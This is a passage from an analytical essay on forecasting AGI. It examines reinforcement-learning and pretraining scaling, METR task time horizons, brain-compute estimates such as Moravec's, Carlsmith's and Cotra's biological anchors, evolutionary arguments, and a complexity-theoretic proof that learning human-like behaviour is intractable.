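R is the share of problems solved after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, and the fitted curve closely predicted the model's performance over the next 50,000.

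The maximum accuracy that reinforcement learning could reach depended on the method. The best recipe leveled off at 61 percent on a set of held-out mathematics problems, and more compute would not have taken it higher. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer had raised this ceiling from 52 percent to 61. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so using more compute for pretraining can raise the limit on what reinforcement learning achieves later.

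*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such curves on models with 12 and 14 billion weights and found that their reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. The paper also compared how often a model solved a problem on one attempt with how often it solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised the first figure and lowered the second, as if the model had become better at using methods it already had but lost some of the rarer ones. But on a puzzle that one of the models almost never solved before reinforcement learning, the first figure rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the second from 34 to 51 percent.

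### Longer reasoning, and how the slopes compare

The other way to use compute is to let the model reason for longer at inference. Reinforcement learning makes this more useful by training the model to use the extra reasoning well.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared the effects of inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 percent to 80. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 percent to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. In a later chart, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score on another version of the test from 26 percent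 to 88, which roughly confirmed the estimate.

A 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT models up to GPT-4, cuts the reducible loss by 56 percent according to the corrected formula. Ord estimated, very roughly, that an equal improvement would take 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by about 9 percent. Once the two use equal amounts, as a company chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Longer reasoning at inference adds nothing to the training cost, but the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model.

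Khatri and colleagues' curve provides a partial check on Ord's figures. If performance starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 100 percent, raising it from 20 to 80 percent takes 16^(1/s) times the compute, where s determines the curve's slope. Ord's two observations for reinforcement learning give values of s between 0.30 and 0.33, so one curve fits both reasonably well. The inference figures give about 0.6. The ceiling also matters. With a low ceiling, even a 10,000-fold increase in compute would not reach 80 percent, while a better training recipe might get there with less. Neither Khatri and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured the largest commercial models. Ord's exchange rate between reinforcement-learning and inference compute therefore still depends on a few company charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, and mostly on one kind of test.

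Ord concluded that reinforcement learning had almost run out of gains that require little compute, and that progress from compute would slow. AI systems have continued to improve rapidly since then, as shown by the proofs and program translations that Genewein and colleagues describe. Companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of this improvement came from more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, larger pretraining runs or better methods. The claim that each further gain requires a large increase in compute is well supported, but the general slowdown Ord predicted has not happened so far.

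### The "wall" of late 2024

In late 2024, news reports said that larger pretraining runs were no longer giving AI companies enough in return, and headlines said scaling had hit a wall. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* included a complaint that scaling laws were supposed to be mathematical laws that could be used to predict a system's performance with reasonable precision.

The formula predicts loss, so a product can disappoint even if its loss matches the prediction. Transformer gives GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, as an example of a disappointing product. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. That could happen even if the scaling law held, because a training run ten times larger lowers total loss by less than 3 percent, and a competitor can easily make up the difference with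 better data or more training on programming tasks.

Growth in the size of the largest pretraining runs slowed, largely because of a shortage of chips. OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning offered similar gains for much less money. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pretraining would scale up again once these cheaper gains diminished.

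More recent results show pretraining loss still falling with compute, at least in smaller runs. Marin's forecast held at 10²³ FLOP. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic reports matching the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. It then scaled its method up tenfold and overtook every openly available base model on tests of text prediction. The larger run used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 300 times less than Grok 4. These results are evidence against a general scaling wall, but the trend could still break at the largest scale, where companies seldom publish their losses. In autumn 2025, You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

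## How lower error turns into abilities

Researchers use scaling laws to forecast how well a model will predict text, but whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do. Nobody has a formula for working out a model's abilities from its prediction error, so researchers have to build the model and test it. Forecasters extrapolate from the test results to estimate what later models will be able to do.

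### What loss leaves out

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most of those tokens are easy to predict. If one token in a thousand is a hard step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 10 to 90 percent, the average loss falls by only 0.0022, or about 0.1 percent of Chinchilla's total loss. Even Marin's forecast, which came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, was not precise enough to show a change of that size.

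Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent.

The loss in a scaling law also covers only pretraining. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he recommends using loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's scores for several OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

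| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss did bring more ability: GPT-4.5's loss was 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. But OpenAI gained more by training o1 and o3 to reason at length, which left the loss almost unchanged. (These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because the figure depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.)

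thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out text to measure with, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact.

None of this refutes the strict scaling claim, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use compute, but it does mean that the best-tested formula in the argument describes only part of how compute produces ability. The size of a training run also explains less about ability than one might expect. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

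### How to time a task

The most influential measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model equipped with software tools then makes six separate attempts at every task. Programs score the attempts, and reviewers look for cases in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

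P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half, and k sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was about 16 hours at 50 percent success and 4 hours at 80 percent, which corresponds to k = 1. With that slope, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 96 percent of one-hour tasks, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of 16 minutes or less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that 50 percent is a low bar. He also notes that the tasks cover software, not general intelligence.

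On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. Many of its failures came from tasks it could not do at all, and trying again would not have helped.

The human times are also longer than they would be for someone who already knows the project, because METR's contractors come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems does not give a model a 1,000-hour horizon, because METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces.

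### Seven months, then less than four

The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates a doubling time of about 110 days. It finds horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in early 2025.

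The growth is real, but its exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the set of tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This widened the gap between the same two models from 16-fold to 59-fold. The data are weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it put at eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

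Forecasters have had trouble predicting progress even a few months ahead. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, measured on different tasks, which is close to the original prediction. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so that one model was weak evidence that the prediction was either too low or too high.

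### From 27 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings. If k stays at 1, a model that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time needs a 50 percent horizon four times as long, and 99 percent reliability needs one 99 times as long. Counting from November 20, 2026 gives these dates:

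| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80 percent | 4.6 | April 2028 | August 2029 |
| 99 percent | 9.3 | August 2029 | April 2032 |

The first date is nine months later with the slower doubling time than with the faster one. Requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 percent delays that date by about two years at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one.

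These dates depend on the 27-hour estimate being about right and on human time remaining a good measure of difficulty for tasks several times longer than almost any METR has timed. They also depend on the causes of the trend continuing. Those causes include spending, chip supply and a steady flow of better training methods, so the extrapolation does not isolate the effect of compute. Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. Even if all these assumptions hold, the forecast covers only self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success.

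An exponential curve fits the past data much better than a straight line, but this is little help in predicting when the growth will end, since an S-curve also looks exponential in its early part. METR does not fit an S-curve because the data contain no sign of a slowdown, so tiny changes in the measurements would produce very different ceilings.

### Inside the AI companies

Critics say that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks seldom require working with others, using scarce resources carefully or avoiding serious mistakes, and that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks and has found that models do worse on messier ones.

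AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, where tasks are less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

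METR's curve allows a rough comparison. Setting k to 1 and using three and six hours for the two ranges gives a horizon of about 0.9 hours from both March figures, and 2.6 and 3.2 hours from the October figures. By this estimate, the horizon in OpenAI's own work is about a ninth of METR's 27 hours, but it doubled every four to five months, nearly as fast as METR's.

Naam is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at the length of tasks that the agents complete 80 percent of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam estimates this length at about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Popular extrapolations of METR's chart give figures 33 to 41 times as high, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

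Part of the difference comes from METR's contractors, who may take up to ten times as long as people who know the work. That could account for nearly all of the ninefold gap at 50 percent success, but not for the gap at 80 percent. Naam's criticism is persuasive where an employer would need the model to be dependable, because the shortfall is worst there. It is less persuasive as a claim that progress on real work is generally slow, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

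### Beyond software tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to cover more than software. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models that do not reason at length have improved by 6 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, which roughly agrees with METR's trend. However, the rule came from models in METR's own sample, so the agreement does not independently confirm the trend.

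Models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at programming. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

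### A ceiling mistaken for a wall

Some extrapolations of test scores predict that progress will stop. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, used a score of 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for AGI. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute, anchored to Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90 percent at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95. At 10²⁶ FLOP, another tenfold increase adds about 3 points, and above 10²⁷ it adds less than one. Shukla concluded that scale alone is no longer a path to AGI.

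Two anchor points cannot determine where an S-curve levels off, because the curve has a slope and a midpoint as well as a ceiling. Shukla tried other types of curve and treated their agreement at high compute as support, but those curves are also built to level off. Shukla also used an exponent of 0.34 for the effect of compute on loss, but this is Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size. The corrected formula gives 0.178 for compute, well outside the essay's uncertainty range of 0.26 to 0.42.

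The stand-in for AGI doesn't work, even using the essay's own numbers. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, four times what the curve requires for 90 percent, so by that standard Meta had enough compute for AGI in 2024.

Every percentage score flattens as it approaches 100, however fast the models are improving. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent has halved its errors but gained only 5 points, and once it gets everything right, the test cannot measure any further improvement. In 2025, Shukla judged the leading models to be at about 90 percent of the achievable score on general tests. Yet the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about five hours in January 2026 to about 16 by May, an improvement that the flattened scores did not show.

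That growth does not prove the strict scaling claim, because better methods contributed to it. Shukla expected further progress from longer reasoning and better training after pretraining. The essay may be right that larger pretraining runs are not enough by themselves, but scores near the top of a test are not evidence for that view.

### The distance that remains

A forecaster would need a scale with equal steps and a known point for AGI to say how far away it is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. A rise from 130 to 140 on an index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but they are much weaker evidence of how many times better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

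Time horizons come closer to a real unit, because an hour of skilled work means the same thing at any point on the chart. But the expert panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody knows what time horizon on software tasks would correspond to that. So Evans's remark that researchers do not know how far they have to go still holds, even though they can now measure how fast they are progressing on some kinds of work.

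The answer depends largely on the abilities that lag. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software. If AI's time horizon for a type of work is one-hundredth of its horizon for software but grows at the same rate, it reaches any given length 6.6 doublings later. That is a delay of two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost four if they double every seven. If the horizon grows more slowly than software's, the delay keeps growing. There is no reliable growth rate for work that depends on judgment, such as choosing a research question, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

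## What the human brain and evolution show about the target

Nobody knows how far today's AI systems are from AGI, but forecasters have one example of general intelligence to measure against. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn almost any intellectual job. Because brains are physical objects, they are an existence proof that the laws of physics allow general intelligence. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence has no comparable example.

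Brains show that some physical system can be generally intelligent, but not that a computer can be, or that training larger language models is a way to get there. A working example can also be hard to copy. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noted that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

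### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

Getting from brains to machines requires one more premise, that a computer can carry out whatever the brain does to produce intelligent behavior. Most AI researchers accept this, as do some of the field's harshest critics. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant it before arguing that nobody will build human-like AI in practice.

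The best-known argument against the premise comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any sound, mechanical proof system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some of these are simply statements that every whole number passes a certain mechanical check.

*Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lays out a version of the argument. Suppose a machine can prove every statement of this kind that an ideal mathematician can. If the mathematician can see that the machine's proofs are sound, the mathematician can also see that the machine's Gödel statement is true, even though the machine can't prove it. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

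The usual reply is that human mathematicians make mistakes, so they are not the flawless reasoners that the argument requires. A program that matched a real mathematician would also probably be far too complicated for that person to verify, and the mathematician could not conclude that its Gödel statement is true without knowing that the program is sound. In any case, AGI only has to work as well as skilled people do. AI systems already do original mathematics. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

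Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that quantum processes inside neurons give the brain its extra power. Quantum effects alone would not put the brain beyond an ordinary computer, which can simulate a quantum computer, although very slowly. Penrose's argument therefore also requires new physics that no computer can simulate, and there is no good evidence for it. The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection, that a computer could behave intelligently without understanding anything. His objection may bear on whether a machine has a mind, but the definitions of AGI concern the work it can do.

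### From the retina to the whole brain

If a computer can do the brain's work, forecasters can try to estimate how powerful the computer must be. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of the book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) started his estimate from the retina, whose function scientists understand fairly well.

About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each carries information about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

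The last step assumes that a cubic centimeter of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimeter of retina, and the result depends heavily on such choices. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10¹³ in the mid-1980s. An early 1970s estimate comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits gave 10¹².

Based partly on models of individual brain regions, Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to reproduce the brain's functions. Simulating a particular person's brain in detail might take 10¹⁹.

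Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first, which Carlsmith trusted most, counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second, and modeling each signal's effect might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The second method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did.

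The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, this is the most FLOP per second the brain could perform. The fourth method uses how fast information moves around the brain, but Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

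| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Forecast for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching in the brain | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of Apollo |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer by about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain regions, scaled up | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer by about 2020 |
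| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | None |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 percent. Even less than 10¹⁵ could be enough, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

### The hardware arrived first

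The hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost roughly $10,000. If performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since then, the same speed costs about $1,000 in 2026. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to do so in the 2020s. The comparison is rough because Moravec counted computer instructions instead of FLOP. Kurzweil's date was too early. A single H100 reaches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and manufacturers have sold the equivalent of millions of them.

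Exceeding one estimate of the brain's computing power was not enough to produce AGI. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 4,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody had software that would make it generally intelligent.

Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, held in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In a discussion that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) hosts online, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

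The forecasts for AI itself are harder to score, because most of their dates have not passed. Kurzweil's date is 2029. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The brain-based method has a decent record of predicting when hardware becomes affordable, but almost no record of predicting when AGI will follow.

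The wide spread in the estimates matters less than it might seem. If only chips improved, at 49 percent a year, going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would take 23 years. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate the same 10,000-fold increase would take less than six years.

### Counting the compute for training

Moravec's method estimates the compute needed to run a finished system and leaves out the compute needed to create one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

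In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to estimate the cost of training. Cotra's report on "biological anchors" forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It combined several estimates:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.
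- The neural network anchors start from a network that does about as much computing as the brain and estimate, from trends in machine learning, how much training it would need. They require more if the network has to wait longer to find out whether an action worked.
- The genome anchor is similar but sets the number of weights by the amount of information in human DNA.
- The evolution anchor is the computing done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

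The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Cotra weighted each anchor, allowed some probability that all of them were too low, and got a median date of 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

The simplest version of the lifetime anchor has already failed. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 500 times the anchor's estimate of 10²⁴, and Grok 4 is not AGI by the definitions used here. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a 30-year lifetime comes to only about 10²⁶ FLOP. Either the brain does much more computing than that, or it learns far more efficiently than today's systems, or it inherits from evolution much of what those systems must learn in training. Cotra expected AI systems to learn somewhat less efficiently than the brain and adjusted the lifetime figure upward.

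An estimate based on the size of the brain is about a million times the lifetime anchor. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, cites a rough figure of 100 trillion weights for a brain-sized network. Training it on 20 tokens per weight would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵, or about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is six times the largest run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. It would also take at least twice as many tokens as all the public text that people have written. Barak warned that there is no reason to expect an artificial network to get the same ability from each weight as a brain does. People also learn from far less text than language models do.

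Cotra's economic assumptions were too cautious. Cotra assumed that chip performance per dollar would double about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 on. Together, these rates increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly tenfold a year. Training compute is therefore rising through Cotra's range much faster than the 2020 forecast implied, but this doesn't show which anchor, if any, is right.

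### Knowing how to use the compute

In a 2021 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that forecasts of this kind had never worked and that Cotra's repeated Moravec's mistake. In his view, brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs. Researchers could also know when a brain's worth of compute will be affordable without knowing when they will learn how to turn it into intelligence. A much better method might produce AGI with far less compute than the brain uses, while the wrong method might fail with any amount.

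Defenders reply that machine learning has changed the problem, because Moravec's computers needed programmers to write the software, while a training run produces software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Carlsmith had written before the dispute that a framework that includes training compute at least begins to measure the difficulty of creating the software. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework was more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for picking a year.

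The reply is partly right, because developers since 2020 have used more compute to obtain many new abilities, including some they didn't know how to program. But the reply works only if some known training method would reach general intelligence at a large enough scale, which is the strict scaling claim. A brain-based estimate can suggest how much compute such a method might need, but it isn't independent evidence that the method will work.

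### What evolution adds

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan, test one component at a time and borrow ideas from nature, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, probably with less searching. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have made similar arguments.

Directed search has large advantages over evolution. Training can adjust billions of weights after every batch of examples, each in the direction that lowers the error. Natural selection acts only on how many descendants an organism leaves, which depends on disease, weather and luck as well as intelligence. But evolution took place across an entire planet and required no simulated environment.

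Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument's weak point in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Any being that wonders how intelligence evolved must live somewhere it did, however rare such places are. Suppose the universe contains 10²⁰ habitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in a hundred, 10¹⁸ planets have intelligent observers. If it evolves on one in 10¹⁵, 100,000 do. In both cases, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since it may have failed to evolve on an enormous number of other planets.

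How much this weakens the argument depends on an unresolved question about probability. One school holds that people should reason as if they were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. In that case, both possibilities predict what people see about equally well, and the objection stands. Another holds that a hypothesis is more likely in proportion to the number of observers it implies. That would favor the easy case by a factor of 10¹³ and largely remove the objection. But by the same rule, people should be almost certain, before making any astronomical observations, that the universe is as crowded as possible, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

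Octopuses solve puzzles, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Crows use tools, and their line separated from that of mammals more than 300 million years ago. Humans could have been here to study evolution even if octopuses and crows had never become clever, so these animals' abilities suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to fairly sophisticated behavior without extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover the last step, to language and science, which happened only once on Earth.

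Engineers also can't repeat evolution's search with the computing power they are likely to have. Growing from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4 to Cotra's 10⁴¹ would take about 20 years of fivefold annual growth, far longer than investors and chip factories are likely to sustain it. With improvements in chips alone, it would take more than 80 years. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on engineers finding large shortcuts. They probably can, which supports the broad scaling claim but is little evidence on whether today's design is already good enough.

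### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, but they claim to prove that training on data cannot produce a machine with human-like or human-level cognition in any realistic amount of time.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free samples of what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A string of n bits describes each situation, s. Out of a fixed set B of possible behaviors, some subset B_s is human-like in that situation. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

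Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are two possible behaviors, one of them human-like, and n is 1,000, then with a margin of 1/n the program has to be right only 50.1 percent of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts.

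Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. It is tractable if some method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a computer receives a size limit k and samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. It must decide whether some efficient program within the limit gets every label right or no program within the limit does noticeably better than guessing, given that one of these is true. A result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) implies that this problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In Hirahara's result, the method for NP problems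 may make random choices.

The rest is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Run the learning method several times with K equal to k, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

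If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably find one that beats guessing, and it can't find one if no program can beat guessing. So the procedure quickly solves Perfect-vs-Chance, and with it every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe this is impossible, so they should conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call any AI system built in the next few decades a "decoy" that may look human-like but will fail under rigorous testing. They also reject building human cognition piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

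### Arbitrary data and worst cases

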